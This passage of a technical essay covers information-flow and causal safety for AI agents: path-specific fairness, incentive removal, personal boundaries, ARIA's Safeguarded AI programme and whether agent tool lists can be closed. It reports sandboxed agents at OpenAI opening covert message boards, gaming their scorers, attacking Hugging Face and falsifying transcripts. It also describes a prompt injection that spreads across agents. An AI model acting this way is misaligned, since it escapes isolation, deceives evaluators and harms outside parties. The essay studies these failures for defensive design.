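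The definition relies on a nested counterfactual, $Y(a, M(a'))$. This is the outcome if the attribute were $a$ but an intermediate variable $M$ had the value it would have taken under $a'$. Nabi and Shpitser compare this to a nicotine patch, which gives a person a smoker's nicotine without the smoke. In hiring, this means changing an applicant's gender while keeping the résumé the same. Experiments that send employers identical résumés under different names approximate this.

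With $a'$ as the baseline, the direct effect and the indirect effect through $M$ are

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(a,M(a'))]-\mathbb{E}[Y(a')], \qquad \mathbb{E}[Y(a)]-\mathbb{E}[Y(a,M(a'))]$$

and they add up to the total effect. If every path is forbidden, path-specific fairness becomes counterfactual fairness, as *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) points out.

### Seven hours' delay

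Suppose $A$ is 1 in a week when Ines has a medical appointment and 0 otherwise. Let $D$ be how many more hours than usual she is busy that week, and $Y$ how many hours later than usual her assistant offers a meeting. They follow the equations

$$D = 2A + u_D, \qquad Y = 3D + A + u_Y$$

where $u_D$ stands for everything else in her week and $u_Y$ for the assistant's own randomness. Both average zero and are independent of $A$. The appointment takes two hours, and each busy hour delays the offer by three. The assistant also adds one hour simply because the appointment is medical.

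If $A$ goes from 0 to 1, the offer comes seven hours later on average. To find the direct effect, leave the busy hours as they would have been without the appointment:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(1,D(0))]-\mathbb{E}[Y(0,D(0))]=1$$

The other six hours come through $D$, because $3\times 2=6$. The definitions treat these two effects differently:

| Requirement | Direct effect (1 hour) | Effect through busy hours (6 hours) |
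|---|---|---|
| Noninterference, whole calendar high | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Noninterference, busy hours low | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Delimited release of the busy hours | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Counterfactual fairness for $A$ | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| No effect along the direct path | Forbidden | Allowed |

Differential privacy doesn't distinguish between the two effects. To hide the whole seven hours at ε = 0.1, the Laplace mechanism would need noise with an average size of 70 hours.

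Counterfactual fairness is the wrong requirement for this assistant. The assistant could satisfy it and still use the rest of the calendar by calculating $D-2A$, the busy hours unrelated to the appointment. But it would then schedule meetings as if the appointment didn't exist, and might offer somebody the hours when Ines is in hospital. The insurer corrects for car color in the same way, but here the appointment's influence is legitimate and shouldn't be removed.

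The correction also shows that forbidding a path can exclude rules that forbidding the total effect would allow. In $Y = 3D-6A+u_Y$, the direct effect of −6 cancels the effect of 6 through $D$, so the total effect is zero. Counterfactual fairness therefore allows the rule, but a ban on the direct path does not.

The three requirements that allow only the effect through $D$ agree because a designer can name the busy hours and all the permitted influence passes through them. They can differ when the same information arrives from two sources. Suppose the assistant may tell people that Ines is away if it learned this from her public website, but not if it learned it from her private calendar. Delimited release of the fact that she is away would let the assistant tell people in either case. A path-specific rule can allow the website's influence and forbid the calendar's, which is closer to how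 people usually treat something told to them in confidence.

The numbers add up because the equations contain only sums. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) warns that direct and indirect discrimination may not combine linearly. Suppose $D=2A$ and $Y=A\times D$, and $A$ changes from 0 to 1. $Y$ stays at 0 if only the direct input changes or only $D$ changes, but rises to 2 if both change. A designer who tested each route separately from this baseline would miss the leak.

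### Removing an incentive to use people

Path-specific effects can also restrict how an agent pursues its goals. Suppose Ines's assistant gets a reward for booking meetings quickly, and correspondents agree sooner when they feel sorry for her. The assistant would then have a reason to mention her illness. This causal route runs from the assistant's action through the correspondents' feelings to the reward.

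*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses graphs of an agent's decisions and goals to determine which variables the agent could have an incentive to observe or control. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) builds on this work to remove incentives to control "delicate" variables. A variable is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and a deliberate attempt to influence it could easily do harm. The paper's examples include users' preferences and political beliefs.

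Under a path-specific objective, the designer evaluates each action $a$ by the reward it would bring if the delicate variable $Z$ developed as it would have under a default action $\bar a$:

$$U(a, Z(\bar a))$$

For Ines's assistant, $Z$ is the correspondent's sympathy and the default action is a neutral message. Any advantage gained by making the correspondent feel sorry for Ines no longer counts, so the assistant has no incentive to seek it.

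Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with the path-specific objective evaluates the short path as if the person were still there, so it takes the long one. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent will use the short path. Similarly, an assistant with no incentive to make somebody reveal a secret might still use the secret once it was revealed.

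Their second test used a simulated service that recommends articles to ten types of user. An ordinary system gradually changed users' preferences to make them more predictable. Path-specific objectives slowed this change without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But preferences still drifted, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat.

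The method is therefore safe only if the delicate variable is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. Secrets are often unstable. An assistant with no interest in revealing Ines's diagnosis could still reveal it while explaining why Thursday is better.

### Where the graph comes from

All these methods need a causal graph, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that in real settings it is unclear how to divide the world into variables. A missing arrow can also change whether a prediction counts as fair. In Kusner and colleagues' first example, the insurer's calculation from race and car color is fair. In their second, a city predicts arrests from race and neighborhood, and neighborhood itself affects arrests because the police are more active in some places than others. With that extra arrow, the same statistical procedure produces an unfair prediction.

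Observing an agent may not be enough to identify the causal arrows. In the simulations of *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026), adding evidence from interventions raised the accuracy of the recovered arrows from 0 to 0.889, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A tester can intervene on the calendar of Ines's assistant but can't control whether a correspondent pities her.

The harness can avoid some of this uncertainty by creating the graph itself. If the model that writes replies receives only the busy hours, the reasons for the appointments have no direct route through that model to the reply. FIDES and secure multi-execution separate data in a similar way. If the model instead receives the whole calendar as text, its designer cannot simply identify one arrow that carries the hours and another that carries the reasons.

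### Effects that experiments cannot determine

Even with the correct graph, an effect may be impossible to calculate from data. Farquhar and colleagues report a theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that this happens when the cause affects an intermediate variable $W$, and $W$ then affects the outcome by both a permitted and a forbidden route.

Suppose Ines's assistant reads her calendar and writes private notes about her week. The notes affect both which slot it offers and how apologetic its reply sounds, but only the first effect is allowed. To isolate that effect, a tester needs to know what the assistant would write if it chose the slot using notes that mentioned the oncology appointment and chose the tone using notes that did not. The tester can't observe this in any single run, because each run has only one set of notes.

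If separate model calls choose the slot and the tone, the harness can give each call a different set. The tester must still assume something about how the random choices behind the two sets are related. Farquhar and colleagues say that path-specific effects become identifiable under such assumptions, which designers can make in simulated environments. If one call writes the whole reply, the harness cannot use different sets for the slot and the tone.

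Nabi and Shpitser argue against improvising a correction when the data do not determine the effect. They say the problem has no solution without further assumptions, and that in a field like predicting reoffending, admitting failure is better than adopting a correction that preserves discrimination.

### Choosing the permitted paths

A causal graph doesn't show which paths are acceptable. Nabi and Shpitser point out that a fitness test may be appropriate for a construction job but not for an accounting job, so the path from gender through the test to the hiring decision may be acceptable for one job and discriminatory for the other.

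Kusner and colleagues discuss university admissions in which women are rejected more often because they apply to more competitive courses. They judge this acceptable if the choice of course is under the applicant's control. Someone who thinks social pressure shaped that choice could accept the same causal graph but forbid the path through course choice. Farquhar and colleagues likewise say that deciding which variables are delicate is a complicated ethical question.

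### Causal tests on language models

Some recent defences for language-model agents use simple causal tests. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes a system that replaces one source in the agent's history with a neutral placeholder and uses a judge model to assess whether the agent would still make a particular tool call. If not, the system raises an alert. In one example, the agent forwards an email only because of an instruction in a malicious message.

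This estimates the effect of a whole source, not of a particular route from it. The judge's self-reported confidence is also not a calibrated probability. Because the system replaces sources one at a time, it could miss an attack that repeats an instruction in two emails. Replacing either email would leave the instruction in the other, so the agent would still make the call.

A test for Ines's assistant could come closer to measuring a direct effect by changing the reason for an appointment while keeping its hours the same. Pandey and colleagues do this with paired runs, although the number of runs needed grows quickly as the effect gets smaller.

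### When the agent adds a route

A capable agent can also change the graph. The equation $D=2A+u_D$ assumes that hospitals determine the length of an appointment. If the assistant can edit the calendar, it could block one extra hour for a haircut and two for oncology. A correspondent who knew this code could infer the reason for the appointment from the busy hours. The information would travel entirely through $D$, the route the designer permitted.

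The designer could prevent this by not letting the assistant edit the busy hours, or by checking each edit as a separate output. But the assistant might also find covert channels of the kind Lampson described, such as how long it takes to reply, and the designer would have to add each one to the graph.

Even a blocked action can create a causal route, because the refusal stays in the agent's history and can influence a later action. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes this problem and proposes a monitor that records a possible causal link between the refusal and the later action. The monitor can include that link because its designers anticipated it, but an agent that can open accounts, write programs and hire people could create variables that were not in the designer's causal graph when the permitted paths were chosen.

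## Protecting the boundaries of persons rather than the labels of data

A causal graph drawn around an agent goes out of date when the agent gains a new way to affect the world, such as by opening an account or hiring somebody, but the people it could wrong stay the same. Some researchers therefore propose defining the property in terms of persons instead of files. The agent would have to preserve a certain separation between each person and the rest of the world, whatever route it used. This would remove the need to list the agent's outputs or label its documents, but it would require establishing where each person's boundary lies.

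### Four parts of the world

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, divides the complete state of the world at time $t$ into four parts. For a person like Ines, they are:

- the interior $V_t$, which includes her thoughts
- the active boundary $A_t$, the features that her interior mainly controls, such as speech and movement
- the passive boundary $P_t$, the features that her surroundings mainly control, such as the light reaching her eyes
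- the environment $E_t$, which is everything else.

In the ideal case, the interior and the environment affect each other only through the boundary. Anyone who knows the state of the boundary then learns nothing more about one side by observing the other. Statisticians call a set of variables with this property a Markov blanket. Critch calls his version approximate, because real boundaries leak, and directed, because it has separate channels in and out.

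He measures the leaks with mutual information, here written $I$, given what the other parts already reveal:

$$\text{Infil}=\operatorname*{Agg}_{t}\, I\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\,E_t \,\big|\, V_t,A_t,P_t\big)$$

$$\text{Exfil}=\operatorname*{Agg}_{t}\, I\big((P_{t+1},E_{t+1});\,V_t \,\big|\, A_t,P_t,E_t\big)$$

Agg combines the figures for all time steps, for instance by taking their average or maximum. Infiltration is the information the environment gives about Ines's next thoughts and actions beyond what her present thoughts, actions and perceptions give. Exfiltration is the information her interior gives about the next state of her surroundings beyond what her actions and those surroundings give. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023) treats infiltration as the violation and exfiltration as a loss of privacy, like having one's mind read. Its examples of everyday leaks are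 viruses coming in and brain waves going out.

Critch also requires a person to keep functioning as a decision-maker. A decision rule takes Ines's interior, actions and perceptions and gives the probabilities of her next interior state and actions. If some rule predicts her perfectly without taking the environment as an input, infiltration must be zero. The rule only has to predict what she does, even if her decisions are bad.

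### How this resembles noninterference

Exfiltration is zero when, for any two interior states $v$ and $v'$ that could occur with the same actions, perceptions and environment,

$$\Pr[P_{t+1},E_{t+1}\mid v,a,p,e]=\Pr[P_{t+1},E_{t+1}\mid v',a,p,e]$$

This is probabilistic noninterference over a single time step, with Ines's interior as the high data. Zero infiltration corresponds to noninterference for integrity, with the environment as the untrusted source.

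| | Noninterference | Zero exfiltration | Zero infiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must have no influence | High or untrusted inputs | Her interior | The environment |
| Must not be influenced | Low or trusted outputs | Her next perceptions and surroundings | Her next interior and actions |
| Exempt route | None | Her actions | Her perceptions |

The last row makes both conditions much more permissive than noninterference. Zero exfiltration works like delimited release where the licensed function is everything Ines does. Zero infiltration works as if she had endorsed everything she perceives. The exemption for actions covers even involuntary ones. Using a camera to infer her pulse from the color of her face doesn't count as exfiltration, because the information came through a feature that her interior controls.

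The exemption matters a great deal for Ines's assistant, because her calendar is outside her skin and so belongs to the environment. If the assistant emailed the details of her oncology appointment to every correspondent, exfiltration would stay at zero, because the information left her interior when she typed it in. A designer could draw a wider boundary that includes the calendar. Critch's examples of boundaries include a fence around a yard, and *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) quotes him adding a digital firewall to the list. But deciding which files fall within Ines's boundary is much the same as labeling them.

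The measures also share the weakness that Smith found in mutual information, which can be small even when the whole secret sometimes leaks. Taking the maximum over time doesn't help, because the figure for each time step is already an average over what might happen. The result also depends on the probability the model assigns to each history, so a boundary can score well simply because the model assigns almost no probability to attacks on it.

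### Finding the boundary

A programmer can read a program's interface from its code, but an agent would have to find a person's boundary in a model of the physical world. *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (Demski, 2023) presents Sam Eisenstat's argument that a Markov blanket cannot identify that boundary.

In a causal model whose variables are the physical conditions in small regions of space and time, a blanket is a fixed set of regions. Suppose Ines turns left if a friend calls to her and right otherwise. A blanket around both streets encloses much that isn't Ines, while a blanket around only one sometimes misses her. Seeing which way she went doesn't help, because a blanket is defined by the model's probabilities before anyone learns the outcome. A modeler could use variables that follow Ines, but would have to locate her first, and the blanket was supposed to be the means of locating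 her.

John Wentworth replied that this applies only to blankets made from the model's original variables. A blanket can also consist of quantities calculated from them, such as the temperature of Ines's skin wherever she is. Demski accepted that the argument relied on an unnecessary assumption. Another reply was that Critch defines the boundary as a function of the state of the whole world, so it can move with Ines.

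But Demski points out that if this repair means the blanket's variables are no longer tied to a causal graph, it is unclear how to recover their causal properties, which Critch needs to distinguish perceptions from actions. Even with a causal graph, the distinction may not be clear. Scott Garrabrant, who otherwise admired Critch's proposal, expected some parts of a boundary to seem controlled by both sides or by neither. A handshake is a plausible example. Critch suggested assigning each feature to the side with more control over it, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit.

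The remaining objection is that a Markov blanket isn't enough to identify a person. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* notes that rocks also have reasonably clear boundaries, which are sturdier and last longer than those of living things. Critch's requirement of a decision-making process would presumably exclude rocks. *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025) tested an automatic search for agents, which classified separate solar panels that behaved identically as a single agent. People rarely behave that similarly, but two copies of Ines's assistant might.

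Philosophers had raised related doubts about the use of blankets in biology, where the neuroscientist Karl Friston made them popular. Bruineberg and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, argue that researchers confuse a tool for statistical inference with a physical border. Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, says that the Markov property does not determine a unique or stationary boundary. Nave (2022), in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, goes further and denies that organisms have stable blankets, because they continually destroy and rebuild their own boundaries. Critch can accept some change because his blanket is only approximate. Clark's point is a bigger problem for a safety rule, because if several boundaries fit Ines equally well, somebody has to choose which one the agent must respect.

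### Two people talking

Suppose Tomas tells Ines whether his job interview went well, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. The information travels from his interior to his speech, then to her ears, and then to her interior. If each time step is a millisecond, the sound reaches her ears in one step and her mind in a later one. Her perceptions account for everything she learns, so infiltration is zero.

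If each step instead lasts a minute, Tomas knows the result at the start of the step, when Ines's ears contain no trace of it, and she knows it too by the end. The environment, which includes Tomas, therefore contains one bit of information about her next state that her earlier perceptions did not, so the same conversation has an infiltration of one bit. Critch leaves the length of the steps to later work and doesn't think it crucial, but in this example it determines whether talking counts as crossing a boundary.

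Short steps don't solve the problem, because a knife also reaches the skin before it reaches anything underneath. If the passive boundary includes every physical detail of the skin, infiltration can stay at zero as the knife goes in. The requirement that Ines continue to function as a decision-maker then has to rule out the stabbing.

With short steps, zero infiltration means that Tomas affects Ines's mind only through her senses. He can satisfy this while lying to, flattering or threatening her. A stricter condition could remove the exemption for perceptions, but that would rule out ordinary conversation, because nothing Tomas said could affect what Ines thought or did next. She would have to give the same reply whether or not he had got the job.

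David Dalrymple, a researcher who has built a safety plan partly on Critch's idea, tries to separate speech from injury in a different way. In a discussion of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024), he treats a boundary as part of a simplified causal model of the world. An action pierces the boundary if it makes that model predict worse, compared with the best model that has the same variables but allows influences across the boundary. A sound loud enough to cause damage pierces it, but ordinary speech doesn't, because the simplified model already includes the usual flow of information through the senses.

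This handles the knife and the conversation, but not manipulation that resembles ordinary persuasion. Dalrymple says that exploiting somebody's existing tendencies is not a violation, and he calls advertising a weak point of the concept. One addition he suggests would stop autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all, but an assistant under that rule could not answer Ines's email. Another is a test for deception, which would require a model of what people believe.

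### Whether consent repairs it

In Critch's account, people can open their boundaries. In his example, two single-celled organisms called Alex and Bailey exchange DNA. Alex crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it if Bailey's own decision rule still operates and leads Bailey to open it. Consent permits the crossing, as it permits the release of data.

People need to be able to let others cross their boundaries. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), Dalrymple gives the example of a patient who wants a surgeon to cut out a tumor. Without a way to consent, she could not stop an overzealous protector of boundaries from blocking the operation. He would prefer a full theory of "boundary protocols" to his own version, but he did not see how to work out the mathematics.

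Consent works less well for conversation. Ines can agree to talk to Tomas, but she can't approve a particular sentence without hearing it. Her agreement may also result from an earlier conversation. If a swindler flatters her until she reveals a password, she has followed her own decision rule throughout, and that rule may even have made it predictable that she would give in. Robust declassification deals with a similar problem by testing whether an attacker influenced the decision to release something. Applied strictly to people, that test would invalidate nearly all consent, since people usually agree to things because somebody asked them.

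Consent between two speakers also doesn't cover the people they discuss. If Ines tells a colleague about Tomas's interview, both may consent to the conversation, and nothing crosses Tomas's boundary because he has already told Ines. A consent rule could require his permission too, but enforcing it would require tracking the information after it left him, as labels do.

### Dalrymple's hypothesis

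Even if boundaries are too crude to deal with gossip, they might still help prevent catastrophes. Dalrymple (2022), in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, proposes that developers build a model of the world that people can understand and check an AI system's plans against it before use. The proposal depends on the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis, which holds that people can understand some set of features of finite trajectories (possible courses of events over a limited time) that can feasibly all be kept near zero. Keeping them there must also give good reason to expect existential safety, meaning that humanity avoids extinction or a comparable disaster.

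Dalrymple was optimistic largely because of Critch and Garrabrant's work. If the features measure violations of boundaries, the developers don't have to specify everything people value. Critch likewise wants to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences, and he suspects very different living systems would converge on respecting them. He calls this speculation, though he thinks there is a theorem to be found.

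The obvious difficulty is that people can come to harm without anyone crossing their boundaries. Dalrymple answered a series of such cases in the 2024 discussion:

| Action | Does it pierce the boundary? |
|---|---|
| Destroying somebody's food sources | Almost surely not |
| Withholding a cure from a dying person | Definitely not |
| Enclosing somebody's house in concrete while they are inside | Probably |
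| Offering a bad trade to somebody influenced by an advertisement | Definitely not |

An agent could therefore starve everyone without violating any boundary. Dalrymple accepts this and would add a handful of positive requirements, such as clean water, food and a hospitable atmosphere. This is consistent with the hypothesis, which doesn't require every feature to be a boundary. But each addition makes it look more like an ordinary list of human needs, and an omission could be fatal. One commenter in the *compilation* imagines an AI system that runs the whole economy until people can no longer manage without it, and then stops maintaining the systems that keep them alive. The reply was that this would be theft if the system had promised to support them. That may be right, but the protection would then come from a promise rather than from a physical boundary such as skin.

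Other harms affect only individuals. A commenter in the 2024 discussion imagines that Bob wants to hurt Steve, so he creates and torments minds that Steve would care about. Bob never tells Steve, so nothing reaches him. This example counts against boundaries as a complete account of how to treat a person, though it does not refute a hypothesis about human survival. The same commenter argues that revising the boundaries to cover such cases would not protect Steve from a cleverer AI system that wanted to hurt him, but grants that boundaries might help against other dangers.

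Another commenter suspected that every definition must fail in one of two ways. If the boundary is narrow, there are easy ways to destroy the person inside it. If it is wide, people cross each other's boundaries constantly, and the definition has to rely entirely on implied consent to separate acceptable crossings from violations. Nobody in the discussion proved this, but Ines's case fits the first failure, because her skin is too narrow a boundary to protect her calendar.

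### The Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple developed his plan into a programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use a mathematical model of an agent's surroundings to keep the agent within agreed limits. He argues that rules about an AI system's inputs and outputs cannot express any physical kind of safety, so the specification has to describe what happens in the environment. Noninterference is a rule about inputs and outputs, so his objection applies to it. The planned demonstrations were in areas such as electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials, where harm is easier to define than harm to a person's mind.

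The programme has since shifted its focus. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced in November that rapid progress in AI had led it to concentrate on general mathematical tools instead of specialized AI systems that would use them. In April, ARIA (2026) reported that Dalrymple had handed over to Nora Ammann. In a new version of *Safeguarded AI* in May, Ammann (2026) wrote that the programme had moved £18 million from machine learning to those tools, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

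Ammann's version keeps the idea of limiting the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing, but does not mention personal boundaries or Markov blankets. The people affected would deliberate to decide which risks are acceptable. None of the programme's stated aims would test whether a set of boundary features is enough for existential safety. The programme focuses initially on cybersecurity, including proof-checked operating-system kernels. Engineers had already proved noninterference for software of this kind. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

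## Can the agent's inputs and outputs be listed and closed?

The proofs about harnesses, the limits on capacity and the causal rules all begin with a list of the agent's inputs and outputs. Supporters of these approaches think a designer can write such a list and enforce it in software. Sceptics reply that an agent in the open world will always have some input or output that nobody listed. Evidence from 2026 suggests that a designer can close the list of tools an agent may call, but that doing so achieves much less than it seems to, because the tools act on services the designer doesn't control.

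### Tools with and without labels

A model can act only through its harness, so if the harness refuses every tool not on its list, the list is complete. Microsoft's products are an early attempt to do this with labels. They use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools on other servers. MCP messages can carry extra information, and Microsoft puts labels there so that a server can label its results and a harness can label its calls.

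Coverage was still incomplete in June 2026. GitHub's server labeled its results only if the user switched the feature on, and Microsoft's gateway covered only selected tools in Work IQ, its servers for workplace mail and chat. Microsoft hopes other servers will follow, and plans to propose adding labels to the protocol.

For an unlabeled tool, the harness can fall back on annotations that MCP already provides. Microsoft suggests defaults like these:

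| What the annotation declares | Default |
|---|---|
| The tool only reads, and only from a closed set of sources | Allow |
| The tool only reads, but reaches the outside world | Allow if everything in the call is public |
| The tool may destroy something | Ask the user |

The harness can also assume that everything in a call may end up in the result, and label the result accordingly. These examples don't cover tools that add something without destroying anything, such as one that sends an email, so somebody still has to write a policy for those. A default also depends on the annotation being accurate, and the names of these annotations all end in "Hint", which suggests that they may not be.

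Some outputs are easy to overlook. An answer that only Ines sees can still leak data if it contains a web link, because opening the link sends the address, and any data in it, to the website's owner. Microsoft suggests treating links to unapproved sites as public channels.

Engineers could fill most of these gaps with enough work, but a single entry on the list, such as a web browser, can connect the agent to almost anyone. The cautious default closes the list by treating everyone reached through that entry as one untrusted party, though a pharmacy that needs to know which medicine to send then gets the same label as everyone else.

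### Ordinary code around the tracked code

Garby and colleagues point out that information tracking can guarantee only the code it covers. Their main example is CaMeL, which tracks labels inside an interpreter. Ordinary Python code outside that interpreter reruns the task when an attempt fails. Whether a label check stops an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit about that secret.

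Most definitions, including TIPNI, allow one such bit per run, but the loop can repeat the leak with a different question each time. A 16-digit card number has $10^{16}$ possible values, fewer than $2^{54}$, so 54 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify it. CaMeL censors its error messages to reduce the leak, but Garby and colleagues note that this provides no formal guarantee.

Their own agent, Randori, avoids this problem for its retry loop by keeping the loop inside the tracked language. But somebody could still run the whole LLMbda interpreter under a scheduler that restarts it after every failure, and the theorem doesn't cover what such a scheduler reveals. The designer could cap the number of restarts or include the scheduler in the proof. Either would help, but the scheduler also writes logs and shares a computer with other programs, and these would still be outside the tracked region.

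### What the model already knows

LLMbda gives a model's response the label of the conversation that produced it. An empty conversation is normally public and trusted, and so is the response to a harmless first question. Suppose a company has trained Ines's assistant further on its customers' old emails, and the model has memorized that she had an oncology appointment. A stranger's question could then lead the model to reveal the appointment in a response labeled public.

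This doesn't contradict the noninterference theorem. The theorem compares two runs of the same model, so the model's weights (the numbers that store what it learned) are a fixed part of the system, not an input. A memorized secret is like a password that a programmer typed into the code.

A designer could instead count the weights as an input and give them the join of the labels of all the training data. This is reasonable for a model that Ines has adapted to her own emails and keeps to herself, since it means only she may read the responses. For a model trained on web pages that anyone could have written, it would make every response untrusted, and a strict integrity rule would then block nearly every action. Giving a response only the conversation's label avoids this, but in effect treats the weights as public and trusted. Training on public text or with differential privacy can make it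 safer to treat the weights as public, but neither method lets the harness identify which response contains a memorized secret.

### Agents that were supposed to be alone

In July 2026, an incident at OpenAI accidentally tested the closed-system assumption. The company was running cybersecurity evaluations with tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes meant to keep the agents away from the internet and the company's other systems. In most training and evaluation settings, OpenAI also intends its agents to be isolated from one another, which means that nothing one agent does should affect what another sees. This is close to Goguen and Meseguer's original definition of noninterference.

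About 1,200 of these agents nevertheless exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, August 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Many of the agents had tasks that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, and they looked for ways to deceive the software that scored them. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

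Integrity failed along with isolation, because messages that should never have reached the agents changed what they did. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack, more than 90% soon took part after receiving such messages from other agents.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the first message board to May. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use a shared internal package service. One agent, missing a file, left a note there asking whether another could supply it. Others found such notes and began leaving their own. They did this with credentials OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any software flaw. Later, agents exploited flaws in the service to reach the internet.

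On July 5, OpenAI took the compromised service offline. On July 5 and 6, it removed the shared credential from new work and restricted the requests agents could make. It resumed the evaluations on July 7, and on July 8 agents used a different feature of the package service to create a new message board.

According to OpenAI, the agents that created it ran on a model whose training had overlapped with the earlier message board. This doesn't prove that the model had learned to look for such channels. If it had, closing that board would have left the knowledge in the model's weights without a label.

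The independent investigation had limits. The three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also had to reconstruct the times of messages. The exact counts may therefore be off, but such errors probably don't cast doubt on whether the communication happened.

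Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had experimented with making their transcripts show a different command from the one that ran. They detected this in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. An auditor who relies on such a transcript may be checking the labels of a command that never ran.

### Configuration or principle?

Much of this was a configuration failure. OpenAI had given many agents the same credential for a service where one could write and another could read. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders connected the activity to an evaluation in which agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand the significance of the message board in early July.

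Read-only access alone might not have isolated the agents, because some first noticed the others through traces left by the others' downloads. Giving each agent its own copy of the package service would have removed those traces and left the agents nowhere to exchange notes. This would have cost more to run but would hardly have hindered the agents' tasks, since most agents had no legitimate need to communicate.

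A proof that the service worked as specified could in principle rule out the software flaws, as proofs do for some operating-system kernels, but it would have to cover a much larger and less orderly product. It still would not have prevented the first message board, because the service was doing what its configuration allowed.

The failure of principle is harder to isolate. Someone had to recognize in advance that a service for installing software could carry messages, and then that it still could after the first repair. Lampson doubted that anyone could list such channels systematically. The new board fits his view, but one failed repair, made in two days, is weak evidence that a complete repair was impossible.

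The conditions were unusual. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and most of the activity came from an unusually persistent research prototype that the company did not intend to release. An everyday assistant might never search for such a route. But OpenAI wanted the sandbox to be closed and had little reason to let the agents meet, whereas Ines wants her assistant to use mailboxes, shared documents and booking sites. These are useful because other people can see what the assistant puts there, so giving her a private copy of each would make the errands pointless.

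CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considered the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security. An incomplete list can be safer if the agent doesn't look for unlisted routes. But the designer then has to rely on the model's behavior, and a proof about the harness was attractive mainly because it would hold however the model behaved.

### Secure agents in an insecure team

Connecting several agents creates a new edge between each pair. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested a team of three agents that each ran CaMeL. The user asked the first agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The second agent read the applicants' details from a database, where an attacker had planted an instruction. The first agent put a summary of those details into its request to the third agent, which sent the messages.

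The planning models of the first two agents never saw the planted instruction. The third agent's planning model did, because CaMeL treats all user input as trusted, and the third agent's user was the first agent. The third agent sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the attacker. Every agent followed its own rules, but the untrusted data became trusted when it passed from one agent to another.

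Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this is a general problem for agents in a hierarchy. They assume that users can request any two tools in sequence, with the first tool's result passed to the second. If there are at least two agents and at least one tool returns untrusted data, some request will let that data influence an agent's plan. An agent that reads the data can include it in an instruction to an agent below. An agent with none below it can return the data to the agent above, which may send it back in a second instruction.

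Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction, which may not depend on any tool's output, and a set of variables, which may. The receiving agent gets the variables with their labels attached, but its planning model has no access to the variables' contents.

They tested this on a version of AgentDojo for several agents, with five models and 949 attacked tasks for each. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL stopped only about nine more attacks out of 4,745 than separate CaMeL did, but all of them had crossed between agents in the way the theory describes. On a benchmark of industrial tasks, running CaMeL separately lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points.

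Multi-CaMeL guarantees less than noninterference, since untrusted data may still determine which branch of a plan an agent takes. It also requires the agents to form a tree, with one agent at the top and a single caller for each of the others. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave open how to protect agents that talk as equals or communicate through shared storage, as the agents at OpenAI did. Ines's assistant and a hotel's booking agent would also be equals, and neither harness could force the other to respect its labels.

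Watching the messages is not an adequate substitute. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that even an observer who knows exactly how often each message occurs may be unable to determine how much the messages reveal about the sender's private data. Senders that leak different amounts can produce the same messages equally often, and the observer doesn't know which private data the sender held when it sent each one.

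Restricting the messages works better. In an experiment by Pandey and colleagues, an agent directs each incident report to one of 16 destinations, and the harness can reduce the agent's message to the destination alone. They consider a private yes-or-no fact that is equally likely to be true or false whatever the correct destination, and prove that the reduced message reveals at most twice the agent's error rate, in bits, beyond what the correct destination reveals. The agent chose the wrong destination in 1.4% of cases, so the limit was 0.028 bits. This limit holds even if the sender and receiver share a secret key. The result is good evidence that a designer can close a narrow channel between two agents, but 16 possible messages are too few for negotiating a hotel booking.

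### What would settle it

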